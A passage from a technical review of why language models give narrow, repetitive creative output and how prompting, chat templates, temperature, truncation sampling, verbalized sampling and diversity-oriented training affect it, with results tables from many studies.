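A small exploratory experiment from late 2025 shows how one default can replace another. Five chatbots (ChatGPT-5, Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote a total of 50 outlines for thriller novels, using either a basic or an enhanced prompt. With the basic prompt, they tended to write about an analytical heroine, such as a forensic accountant, investigating a corporate conspiracy. With the enhanced prompt, the forensic accountants and tidy endings disappeared, but the models now wrote domestic psychological thrillers about female caregivers in their thirties, with morally ambiguous plots that ended in tragedy.

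AI judges put the average diversity between models at 64.45% for the basic prompt and 58.89% for the enhanced one. This is weak evidence that detail makes models more alike. If the outlines were split evenly, each model wrote only five per prompt, so the drop could be chance. All five models also received the same extra instructions, so their outlines would share whatever those instructions required. If the enhanced prompt asked for moral ambiguity, finding it throughout the outlines would not be evidence of collapse. The caregivers are better evidence of a new default, unless the prompt asked for them too.

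Detail can also narrow the answers of a single model, as when Claude named every software developer Marcus Chen in Voss's test.

A prompt can make answers more unusual without making them more varied. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, using ten versions of the prompt and collecting 100 answers to each. The version of the prompt explained 36% of the variation in originality, almost as much as the choice of model (41%). But answers can score as original even if they are all alike, as on Wenger and Kenett's tests. In *IDEAFix* (2026), specific briefs and keywords made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models remained close in meaning.

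### Changing the brief each time

*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that varied briefs produce more varied writing. Wilkens had GPT-5 write the opening chapters of novels in three genres. The basic prompt was a single line asking for the first chapter. The full brief told the model to write as an expert novelist, plan the chapter first and draw on a short biography of an imaginary author. A program picked the biography at random. For literary fiction, it chose from 233 biographies, each modelled on a real prize-nominated writer. The table shows the average similarity between embeddings, so lower numbers mean more variety.

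| Genre | One-line prompt | Full brief, random biography | Published novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary fiction | 0.682 | 0.580 | 0.635 |
| Science fiction | 0.665 | 0.601 | 0.653 |
| Mystery | 0.657 | 0.610 | 0.647 |

Literary chapters that shared a biography had an average similarity of 0.71, slightly higher than with the one-line prompt, so repeating one full brief did not increase variety. Two random chapters share a biography only about 0.4% of the time, so the 0.580 figure comes almost entirely from pairs with different biographies. Wilkens did not test each part of the brief separately, but the chapters with a shared biography also had all the other instructions, and those instructions did not make them more varied.

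Adding a detail to a prompt doesn't always make the answers more varied. Most of the literary prompts also named a year between 2005 and 2016, but this made no difference to the average similarity, which was 0.580 with a year and 0.581 without one. Published literary fiction barely changed over that period, so the year may have provided little information about what to write.

The generated chapters also appear more varied than the published novels, but this comparison is less reliable. Each novel's embedding is an average over the whole book, which smooths out details of individual scenes and could make novels look more alike. Wilkens checked that a novel's opening resembles the rest of it, but did not report how much different novels' openings resemble each other.

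### Where the details come from

Someone has to supply the varied details, and if the model invents them, its defaults may reappear in the brief. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a relevant experiment in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. AI did every stage for some stories, while for others a person wrote the plan and AI did the rest.

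Stories that began with a human plan were more varied than all-AI stories, and remained so through all the later AI stages. Raters found the two groups about equally creative. The all-AI chains also began with a plan, so the gain came from having a person write it. Having people write the draft or the reviews instead added much less variety. Having them do the revising added more, but the stories were less creative. Only 24 chains had a human plan. Because different people wrote those plans, the result concerns variety across many users and doesn't show that an AI would produce varied stories by writing repeatedly from one person's plan.

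Personas written by language models seem to help less. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, gave models 100 creative writing prompts with no persona, a detailed persona or a shortened one. For example, they cut "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy" and further details down to "a PR manager." DeepSeek-V3's n-gram diversity score was 3.15 with no persona, 3.23 with short personas and 3.26 with detailed ones. A measure of similarity in meaning stayed at 0.58 throughout. But each score compares answers to 100 different prompts, so the experiment can't show how much answers to the same prompt would vary across 100 personas.

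An easier way to get more varied answers is to add a random word unrelated to the request. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, put such words in front of requests like "Name 10 Hollywood actors" and collected 100 lists for each request. The typical number of different items rose from 18 to 35 for Gemma 3 4B, but only from 16 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a further test on Gemma, ten random words worked no better than one.

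Some of the extra items may be mistakes, since Agrawal and Goyal did not score accuracy. Gemma's count rose from 22 to 32 on a set of requests that included "Name 10 largest African countries by area," which has only one correct list. The tests also covered only lists, so it is unclear whether a random word would change the plot of a story.

### The chat template

Chat software usually wraps the user's request in a chat template, a fixed layout that the user never sees, with markers that show whose turn it is. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested five chat models on nine tasks in *The Price of Format*, with the template and with the bare instruction. The answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. In one test, they requested a random news item 1,024 times. With the template, nearly all the items were about science, while the bare instruction also produced items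 about sport, health and politics.

Yun and colleagues then removed the template in steps. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant," restored only part of the variety. Asking for creativity while keeping the template did little for stories. On Reddit story prompts, it raised a small Llama model's average distance between answers from 0.329 to 0.343, while removing the template raised it to 0.477. For book recommendations, asking for creativity made the answers much less varied. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that adding "be as creative as possible" hardly changed the diversity of stories. Bolder system prompts, however, helped on Wenger and Kenett's creativity tests.

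The markers themselves might narrow the answers, or they might bring out behaviour the model learned alongside them. To investigate, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3B Llama base model on the same data with and without the markers. The table shows the average distance between answers on three story tasks.

| Training and prompting | WritingPrompts | ROCStories | Story Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers in both | 0.425 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
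| Markers in training only | 0.551 | 0.474 | 0.456 |
| Markers in neither | 0.526 | 0.398 | 0.391 |

The last two rows are roughly equal only for WritingPrompts, though Yun and colleagues consider them roughly equal overall. On the other two tasks, the model trained and prompted without markers produced almost as narrow a range of outputs as the one trained and prompted with them. Most of the gain in variety on those tasks came from prompting a model in a format it had not been trained to answer in. This fits the idea that the template leads the model to write as the assistant, and that the assistant's habits narrow the stories.

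Removing the template also made the model worse at following instructions. Its score on IFEval, which tests this ability, fell from 31% to 16%, slightly below the base model's 18%. Some of the added variety in the stories may therefore come from text that doesn't do what the prompt asked.

### When a model doesn't follow the brief

People using an ordinary chat window can't remove the template, so they depend on the model's steerability, its ability to depart from its default when prompted to.

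A long prompt can constrain a story less than it seems to, because models ignore parts of it. Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues (2024), in *CS4*, had 7B models revise a story to meet between 7 and 39 constraints. From the fewest constraints to the most, the share met fell by about 35% for Llama 2 and 20% for Gemma. The variety of the wording changed little for most models. They suggest that a detailed prompt leaves fewer relevant training examples to draw on but also offers more ways to combine the constraints, and that these effects cancelled out. They collected only one story per model for each prompt, so they didn't measure whether a model repeats itself when it gets the same prompt again.

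Post-training can also damage steerability directly. Dierking and colleagues, whose models learned to favour one side of everyday dilemmas, also instructed those models which side to take. A dilemma counted as steerable only if the model could take either side when instructed to, such as choosing the individualist answer when told to be individualist and the collectivist answer when told to be collectivist. A model that always gives the answer it was trained on therefore scores zero, even though its answers match half of the instructions.

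The table shows results for Llama 3.1, averaged over both sides of six cultural dimensions. The last column shows the same models' results after a repair that trained them only to recognise which answer fits which view.

| Share of new dilemmas | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Takes either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
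| Recognises the answer for either side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steerability fell early in training. By step 48 of more than 1,300, the model could take either side on only 27% of the dilemmas.

A model can have a narrow default and still be steerable. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, it almost always chose the trained side by default, whatever the value of β. But at β = 2 it could still take either side on more than 80% of the dilemmas, compared with less than 25% at β = 0.05. With RLHF, steerability declined during training at every β, and it declined faster when β was low.

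### Failing to recognise a view and declining to give it

A model that gives the wrong side may be unable to identify which answer fits the requested view, or it may be able to and still give its usual answer. To test which, Dierking and colleagues showed the model the same dilemma with a description of one view and asked only which answer expressed that view. The model also failed this test on most of the dilemmas where steering failed, and a small share of the failures were cases where it could identify the right answer but did not give it.

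Training on recognition alone restored both recognition and steerability, and left the default answers mostly unchanged. This supports a link between recognition and steerability but doesn't prove that one causes the other. Dierking and colleagues point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one could carry over to the other.

The models may not have forgotten the opposing view. A model that has learned to pick the individualist answer to every question would fail the recognition test even if it still understood collectivism. When Llama had to answer in its own words, a judge rated how well it argued for the requested side, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Before training, it averaged 6.28. Near the end of training, it still scored 4.89 when told to argue against what it had been trained on, although it could take either side on fewer than 1% of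 the multiple-choice questions.

The link is also less clear in a second dataset, built from Pew opinion surveys. On political questions, one-sided training reduced steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. The repair then raised both to about 65%.

### From multiple choice to fiction

Of these results, the answers in Llama's own words are the closest to fiction, and they show a much smaller loss of steerability than the multiple-choice scores. The training was also far more one-sided than a chat model's usual training, which includes many kinds of stories. Finished models can follow some instructions that go against their defaults, as GPT-4o did when it played Qraitem and colleagues' evasive characters. The dilemma study therefore shows that post-training can reduce steerability, but not that it has done so for stories.

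A model might recognise an unresolved ending but still tie up the plot in the last paragraph when it tries to write one. Multiple-choice questions miss this failure because they supply both answers and the model only has to pick one. Researchers could test for it by asking the public Olmo checkpoint from each training stage to pick the unresolved ending from a pair, then to write a hundred stories that end unresolved. If the model kept picking correctly but wrote fewer unresolved endings after each stage, training on recognition would probably not fix the problem.

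## What raising the temperature changes

Another way to seek variety is to keep the same prompt and raise the temperature, which makes the probabilities of possible next tokens more even. Suppose a model chooses between three settings for a story, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2, these become about 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08, so about three in four stories still have the most likely setting. Reducing its share to half would take a temperature of about 5.5.

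Real defaults can be much stronger. In Ansari's random-number test, the chat version of Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of 99.96%. If the other 29 numbers shared the rest equally, raising the temperature to 2 would lower that only to about 90%.

### Why the grammar goes first

The software applies the temperature at every token, not just where the model picks a setting or a name. At most points in a story, only a few tokens make sense, but tens of thousands of others each still have a tiny probability.

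Suppose the example also includes 10,000 nonsensical tokens with a combined probability of 0.1%, and the three settings keep their relative proportions. The last column assumes every token in a sentence carries the same risk.

| Temperature | Default's share of the three settings | Chance of a nonsensical token | Chance that a 20-token sentence has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.1% | 98% |
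| 1.2 | 91% | 1.4% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 16% | 3% |
| 2 | 76% | 71% | almost 0 |

As the temperature rises, sentences become incoherent while the default answer is still much more likely than the alternatives. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) argues more generally that grammar and meaning rule out most tokens at most positions, so raising the temperature at every position makes the model in effect unlearn the rules of the language.

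They separate two things that "diversity" can blur together. Precision is the share of a model's output that is plausible as human text, and recall is the share of human text that the model covers. Since a model gives every text some probability, they need a graded version of recall:

Recall(λ) = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)/λ), summed over all texts x

P is the human distribution and Q is the model's. With λ = 0.1, a text counts as fully covered if its probability under Q is at least a tenth of its probability under P. Random gibberish does not increase recall, though it does increase most measures of variety.

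In a simplified case with an exact solution, recall typically rises with temperature at first, peaks, and then falls below its value at a temperature of 1. In an experiment with OLMo 1B, a small model fine-tuned on stories from WritingPrompts, recall estimated from samples improved little or not at all before it fell as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.8.

This also suggests why temperature can't restore variety that training has removed. Temperature never changes how tokens rank by probability. If training has pushed a good idea down to the same probability as a nonsensical token, any temperature that brings back the idea also brings back the nonsense. Verine and colleagues didn't test models before and after preference training, so applying their argument to chat models is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

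They propose training for recall and letting users lower the temperature if they want more precision. One of their modified training losses raised OLMo 1B's recall on stories from 8.9 to 12.6, while precision stayed at about 81. On larger models, recall rose but precision fell sharply, and training with the new losses was sometimes less stable than ordinary training.

### Cutting off the tail

Developers usually deal with the nonsense by removing unlikely tokens before sampling. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that do this, top-p and min-p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction p of the most likely token's.

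In the example with 10,000 nonsensical tokens, the order of the steps matters a lot. Applying a top-p of 0.9 before the temperature leaves only the default setting, because it already has about 95% of the probability, and no temperature can then change the result. Applying the same top-p after a temperature of 2 keeps all three settings, but also about 8,600 of the nonsensical tokens. A min-p of 0.1 applied after the temperature works better here because it keeps only the three settings, and the default's share falls to 76%.

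*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) points out that a setting for a sampler like top-p that works well at one temperature may not work at another. Some newer methods avoid this by keeping the same tokens at every temperature. *Top-nσ* (2024) keeps tokens whose raw scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest score, and *Min-k Sampling* (2026) cuts at the steepest drop in the ranked scores. Both make high temperatures safer. But a cut-off only removes tokens, so it can't add options that the model didn't already have.

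### Stories by ten models and by people

Whether any of this produces different stories depends on how similar they are to begin with. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared ten models with human writers on 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts. Four were large models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5), three were open models of around 30B parameters, and three were copies of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, one saved after each of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

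Each model wrote two stories per prompt. The two human stories for each prompt were 200 to 300 words long, had at least 100 upvotes, and were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have copied the other's idea.

Judges saw a reference story and two others written for the same prompt, and picked which of the two had the narrative closer to the reference. They compared themes, events and outcomes, and ignored style, names and setting. A story about a lighthouse keeper and one about a clockmaker would count as similar if they had the same plot.

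People judged 100 of these sets, with two judgments for each, and agreed with each other 86% of the time.

| Reference story | Choice | Result | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a model | Same model or a person | Same model, 100% | 7 |
| By a model | Another model or a person | Other model, 91% | 28 |
| By a model | Same model or another model | Same model, 89% | 18 |
| By a person | Another person or a model | Model, 73% | 11 |

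The second row is the fairest comparison. "A person" means a different author each time, so one would expect one model's stories to resemble each other more than two people's stories do. But different models' stories also resembled each other more than they resembled people's. The last row suggests, more surprisingly, that a person's story is usually closer to a model's than to another person's, but it is based on only 11 sets.

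To check this on a larger scale, D K and Hatzel used three automatic methods. GPT-5 judged some sets directly. For others, GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, events and outcome, and they compared embeddings of the summaries. They also trained a small model on GPT-5's judgments. The three methods agreed with the human judges 81%, 82% and 77% of the time, respectively. All three depend on GPT-5, so they could share its mistakes.

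The embedding method covered 53,240 sets. When the reference was a model's story and one of the candidates was written by a person, the human story was the closer match only 9% to 17% of the time, depending on the model. When the reference was written by a person, another person's story was a closer match than a model's only 31% of the time, which agrees with the small human test. For most of the large and mid-sized models, a story matched the same model's other story in 80% to 90% of comparisons. The rate was lower for Kimi, at 74%, and lowest for Olmo's SFT version, at 63%.

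### A generic narrative

D K and Hatzel conclude that large models converge on a "mean" narrative. If human stories are points scattered around this mean, the average squared distance between two of them is twice their average squared distance from the mean. A model that always writes the mean story could therefore be closer to human stories, on average, than they are to each other, even though its output has no variety.

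GPT-5's direct judgments are consistent with this. The table shows how often GPT-5 chose another person's story over a model's when a person had written the reference, counting only cases where it reported full confidence.

| Models in the comparison | Person's story chosen |
|---|---|
| Four large models | 7% |
| Three mid-sized open models | 22% |
| Three copies of Olmo 3 7B | 50% |

The small Olmo models' stories were no more similar to human stories than human stories were to each other, but the models' stories were still similar to one another. D K and Hatzel attribute the convergence to greater size and more post-training. The three groups also differ in developer and training data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these factors. Keeping only confident judgments favours easy cases, although the team saw the same trends without that filter.

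Another limit of the method is that it shows which of two stories is closer, but not by how much. A model could become noticeably more varied and still lose every comparison with people.

### Asking for something different

In the test of negative prompting, the models in each group took turns writing stories. Each model saw all the earlier stories by every model in its group and was told to make the next one as different as possible. Each model's stories became less like its own earlier ones, but they mostly still resembled each other more than they resembled the other models' stories. As a group, the models' stories remained much closer to one another than to stories by people.

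In NoveltyBench, by contrast, asking for a different answer each time brought models close to human variety. The results are compatible, because NoveltyBench would count two stories with different plots as distinct. But D K and Hatzel's judges must always pick the closer story, and two model stories with different plots may still share a theme or a tidy ending that a person's story lacks.

D K and Hatzel didn't test telling a model what to leave out, which is a narrower kind of negative prompt. The nearest evidence comes from Mozo Quesada and colleagues, whose list of forbidden names replaced the old overused names with new ones. "Do not write about a lighthouse" would probably keep out the lighthouse but leave the rest of the story to the model's other defaults.

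### Temperature and stories

D K and Hatzel tested temperature on only the three Olmo copies. They combined five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 with four values of top-p from 0.85 to 1.0, and used the small trained judge to compare the stories. Top-p made no consistent difference. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the resemblance among the SFT version's stories from 99% to 77%, but had little effect on the DPO and reinforcement learning versions.

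This supports the idea that temperature has less effect after preference training. It is weaker evidence that high temperatures fail, because the test stopped at 1.0, where the model samples from its unaltered distribution. According to the abstract, temperature scaling fails to address the problem in general, but the test included none of the large models and no temperatures high enough to flatten the distribution.

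In an older study, *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) tested higher temperatures. They gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2.0. They allowed only the 50 most likely tokens at each step because the text would otherwise have deteriorated quickly. Their baseline was the story the model writes when it always takes the most likely token.

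The embeddings of 100 stories per temperature overlapped heavily across temperatures. Stories generated at higher temperatures weren't much further from the baseline than those generated at lower ones, though in a small sample they covered a larger area of the embedding space.

The team then had 36 people rate 31 of the stories on five-point scales. Each 1-point increase in temperature raised novelty, compared with the baseline story, by about 0.31 points and lowered coherence, or how easy the stories were to follow, by about 0.24 points. Over the whole temperature range, that comes to roughly 0.6 points more novelty and 0.5 points less coherence. Temperature didn't significantly change how typical the stories seemed or how well their sentences connected. This is only indirect evidence about mode collapse, because the raters agreed only loosely about novelty and a story can differ from the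 baseline but still resemble other high-temperature stories.

### Heating only some tokens

If the problem comes from raising the temperature for every token, one solution is to raise it only for tokens that can vary without causing errors. Troshin and colleagues tried this on maths problems with Llama 3.1 8B. In one example, the model has to write the price of some football boots. The most likely token, 20, leads to the right total, while 30 leads to a wrong one. Elsewhere in the solution, the model could use many different words without making an error.

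They define the risk of sampling at a given point as

risk(x) = R(x) − E[R(x, v)]

Here x is the text so far, and R(x) is 1 if the model reaches the correct answer by always taking the most likely token from there on, and 0 otherwise. The second term is the average result if the model samples a token v and then continues in the same way. The researchers measured this risk on several hundred solved problems and trained a simple classifier to predict it from the model's internal activity. When the predicted risk is high, the software takes the most likely token. Otherwise it samples at the chosen temperature, with a min-p of 0.1.

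The experiments used temperatures up to 3 and measured the balance between accuracy and the variety of wording among correct solutions. On grade-school problems, the method scored 0.42, compared with 0.38 for min-p alone and 0.32 for top-p. Its advantage was small at temperatures up to 0.5 and grew as the temperature rose.

Nobody knows whether this would help with stories. The classifier learns from problems with checkable answers, which plots don't have. It also preserved variety in wording, which chat models' stories already have plenty of. A tool for fiction would need to do almost the opposite, finding the few tokens that determine a story's ideas and flattening the probabilities there much more than elsewhere.

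### Where a higher temperature helps

These studies used different models and measured different things, so their results don't form a single curve.

| Study | Model | Temperatures | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peeperkorn and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.001–2.0 | Novelty against one baseline story |
| Verine and colleagues | OLMo 1B, fine-tuned on stories | 0.1–1.8 | Coverage of human stories |
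| Troshin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 3 | Wording of correct maths solutions |
| D K and Hatzel | Olmo 3 7B after SFT, DPO and RL | 0.2–1.0 | Which story has the closer plot |

Raising the temperature helps most clearly when it has been set low. Sampling at 0.2 suppresses variety the model has, and going back to 1 restores it, at least for a model that has had only SFT. A modest increase can also help someone who wants just a handful of answers, because it makes the less common ones more likely to turn up early. It works best when the model already gives several good options a fair probability and a cut-off such as min-p keeps out the nonsense. If the default answer has a probability of 99.9%, the others are too unlikely for a modest increase to help much. No study here tested temperatures above 1 on stories from a recent large chat model.

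### Models that no longer offer the setting

Many users can no longer change the temperature. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature and top-p settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so the settings are unavailable for those models. Developers can set a temperature for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only if they turn reasoning off.

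Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values return an error. According to OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic had already dropped these settings with Claude Opus 4.7. For Claude models that do accept a temperature, *Request and Response* in Amazon's AWS documentation gives a range of 0 to 1 and a default of 1, so developers can only lower it, which sharpens the distribution.

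Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can still choose any temperature. Users of closed models that don't offer the setting have to change the prompt to get more varied answers.

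## What the attempted remedies show about the cause

Remedies that restore variety help test what removed it. If changing the prompt restores variety, the model must still be able to write the missing answers. If changing the reward or training set restores it, the original one probably contributed to the collapse. But a remedy can work around a problem and leave its cause in place, and a diversity score can also rise because the answers got worse.

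### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling needs no training. The user asks for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. The standard prompt from Zhang and colleagues requests a set number of answers, usually five, in a structured format. Each answer comes with a number between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of how likely that answer is among all the answers it could give. In a chat window, putting "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" before the request does much the same.

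Zhang and colleagues explain the method by imagining a model so collapsed that it always gives its most likely reply. If the user asks for one joke, the model gives the same joke every time. If the user asks for five, the most likely reply is a list of five different jokes, and picking from it at random yields each joke a fifth of the time. If the list includes probabilities, the user can pick jokes according to them, which could in principle reproduce the base model's distribution.

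The proof shows only that a list of answers with their probabilities can represent the base model's distribution. It assumes that the model lists every possible answer and knows the right probabilities. In the tests on poems, stories and jokes, the probabilities don't affect the selection, because every listed answer counts once.

A simpler explanation covers lists with and without probabilities. The model writes each answer after seeing the earlier ones:

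P(y₁ … yₖ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

Suppose a model chooses among three settings for a story, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, and never repeats a setting within a list. Once it has used the most likely setting, the second setting's probability rises to 0.04/0.05, or 80%. A list of three therefore includes every setting, however likely the first one was. Raising the temperature enough to have a similar effect would ruin the grammar.

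### How much comes from listing alone

Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers to each request with each of several prompts. They asked for one answer 30 times, for another answer on each turn of a conversation, or for six lists of five answers, with or without probabilities. The table gives the average distance between the answers' embeddings across models, as a percentage.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
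|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Another answer each turn | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Plain list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| List with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| List with probabilities, after reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

The plain list accounts for about 66% of the standard method's gain on poems, 59% on stories and 89% on jokes. Adding probabilities helped on average, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 wrote slightly more varied poems with the plain list.

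Quality fell slightly. On a 100-point scale, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, the average score for stories fell from 59.3 to 56.5, and the scores for poems and jokes fell by about a point. Accuracy on factual questions and refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

People also rated pairs of answers, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Each row covers one model.

| Task and model | One answer | Plain list | List with probabilities |
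|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, Qwen3 235B | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The human ratings rose less than the embedding scores, although the scales aren't directly comparable. For DeepSeek-R1's stories, the embedding score rose from 24.8 to 41.8 with a plain list and 49.0 with probabilities, but readers saw almost no benefit until the prompt asked for probabilities. For jokes, nearly all the gain on both measures came from asking for a list. Each human rating comes from only 30 pairs, and a single person judged most of them.

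A model can also return the same varied list every time. If it gave the same five jokes in all six lists, the average distance between jokes would still be 83% of the score for 30 jokes that all differed equally from one another. Something like this seems to have happened when Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states. Asked for one state at a time, it nearly always answered California. With verbalized sampling, it gave five lists of 20, and California came up only five times in the 100 answers. But those answers covered only 20 states, so unless the lists contained repeats or errors, all five contained the same 20 states.

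That is still useful to someone who wants twenty ideas, but less so to a researcher simulating a population or to a thousand users who each want a unique story.

### Larger models and earlier checkpoints

Zhang and colleagues report that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much from verbalized sampling as smaller ones, but their results for individual models support this only for poems. The table shows how many points each model gained with the standard prompt.

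| Model | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.6 | 10.2 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 12.4 | 37.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.8 | 11.2 | 36.8 |

Even on poems, the difference in gains between larger and smaller models comes entirely from Gemini. GPT-4.1 gained clearly more than its smaller version only when it reasoned first. This is weak evidence that larger models have more hidden variety for a prompt to bring out.

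An experiment with the Tülu 3 70B checkpoints shows that much of the variety that seemed lost after DPO was still available from the same weights. The base model's diversity score was 22.5%. After DPO, the score was 5.3% when the researchers asked for one answer at a time and about 15% when they used verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling therefore recovered about 56% of the loss and brought the score to about 67% of the base model's.

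Zhang and colleagues present the method as a consequence of their theory that raters' preference for familiar text causes mode collapse. But its success doesn't favour that theory over the others, because asking for a list would help whether the default came from raters, from narrow fine-tuning examples or from the base model.

### What the stated probabilities mean

Zhang and colleagues checked the probabilities by asking two models to list every US state with a probability for each. They compared the results with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents. GPT-4.1's stated probabilities had a KL divergence of 0.139 from the web frequencies, compared with 0.438 for a plain list that named every state once and 0.542 for 50 separate answers. Claude 4 Sonnet gave similar results.

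So the numbers reflect how often people write about each state, but not how often Claude names it, since Claude names California almost every time. The coffee jokes show the same mismatch. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the model lists five jokes with probabilities that add up to 0.62, and the joke about the police report isn't among them. If those numbers were right, that joke would have a probability of at most 0.38 and would come up five times in a row less than 1% of the time.

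How the number is defined hardly seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions, including "confidence" and perplexity, a measure that a model can't readily calculate for its own answer as it writes. All seven increased variety, and none was consistently best. When the prompt asked only for answers with a probability below some threshold, lowering the threshold usually increased variety further. The request for probabilities may therefore work mainly as a hint that unusual answers are welcome.

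Research on other tasks gives no general reason to trust the probabilities that models state. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews earlier findings that the confidence models state is often too high. Asking for a distribution that adds up to 1 improved calibration on several sets of questions but worsened it for Qwen3-4B on a set of difficult maths problems. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), models shared probabilities to work together. GPT-4.1 mini's stated probabilities were less accurate than the frequencies in its repeated answers, while GPT-5.4 nano's were more accurate. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes an attempt to train models to sample from the distributions they state.

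Liu and colleagues question whether probabilities add anything to a list. They asked models simple questions with many valid answers and measured the share of those answers each model covered in a list of up to 100.

| Model and place of the instruction | Plain list | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, user's message | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 83.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 92.8% | 87.2% |
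| GPT-4o, system prompt | 76.3% | 77.6% |

They conclude that verbalized sampling does about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. This is true when the original version, which puts the instruction in the system prompt, is compared with a plain request in the user's message. But when both instructions were in the same place, asking for probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons. For GPT-4o, the instruction's position mattered much more than the probabilities did. Neither result settles the question for stories, where human ratings showed a larger benefit from asking for probabilities.

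### Rescaling the rewards

Several training methods test the theory that the reward objective itself picks a winner. GX-Chen and colleagues designed Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) from their formula for when two answers become equally likely. It takes a good answer that the reference model finds likely, a, as an anchor. Every other good answer y then gets the reward

R′(y) = R(a) + β × [log π_ref(a) − log π_ref(y)]

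The rewards of bad answers stay the same. Suppose the reference model gives one good story a probability of 0.6 and another 0.006. At β = 0.01, the rarer story needs only 0.046 more reward to become as likely as the other. This correction is small because β is low, which is also why ordinary training narrows the model's answers so much.

GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety without a loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. This supports their view that the objective can narrow a model's outputs, but it doesn't show that the objective caused the default answers of today's models.

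MARA also equalises the probabilities of texts, not ideas. If the model can write a thousand good versions of a lighthouse story and ten of a story about a bus driver, giving each text the same probability still produces a lighthouse story 99% of the time. And training can't raise the reward of an answer that the model never generates.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by its current probability. The model should then give answers in proportion to their rewards, so two answers with rewards of 0.9 and 1 would come up about 47% and 53% of the time. They attribute mode collapse to maximizing average reward, while GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to the target that the reward and the KL penalty define together. Success with either method wouldn't show which explanation is right, because both methods counteract the concentration of probability on a few answers, whatever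 caused it.

### Preferring rare good answers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the training method but changes the preference pairs. Its technique, DivPO, samples several answers to a prompt and scores their quality. It then picks a rare answer from the good ones as the preferred answer and a common one from the poor ones as the rejected answer. A threshold sets how good an answer must be to count as good.

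Training the Llama 3.1 8B chat model with DivPO increased the number of distinct words in its answers by 35.1%, and improved their quality, when answers counted as rare if the model gave them a low probability. The increase was only 2% when a language model judged which answers were rare. Preference training can therefore increase variety if the pairs favour it, although distinct words are a poor guide to distinct ideas.

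Song (2026) reports in the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that Chung and colleagues reweight the training examples to favour unique answers, but gives no figures for the effect.

### Rewarding difference between roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA), which adds variety to the reward directly. Training repeats these steps:

1. The model answers the same request six times. Each time, the system prompt assigns it a different numbered role, such as "You are role 1."
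2. A reward model scores each answer, sᵢ.
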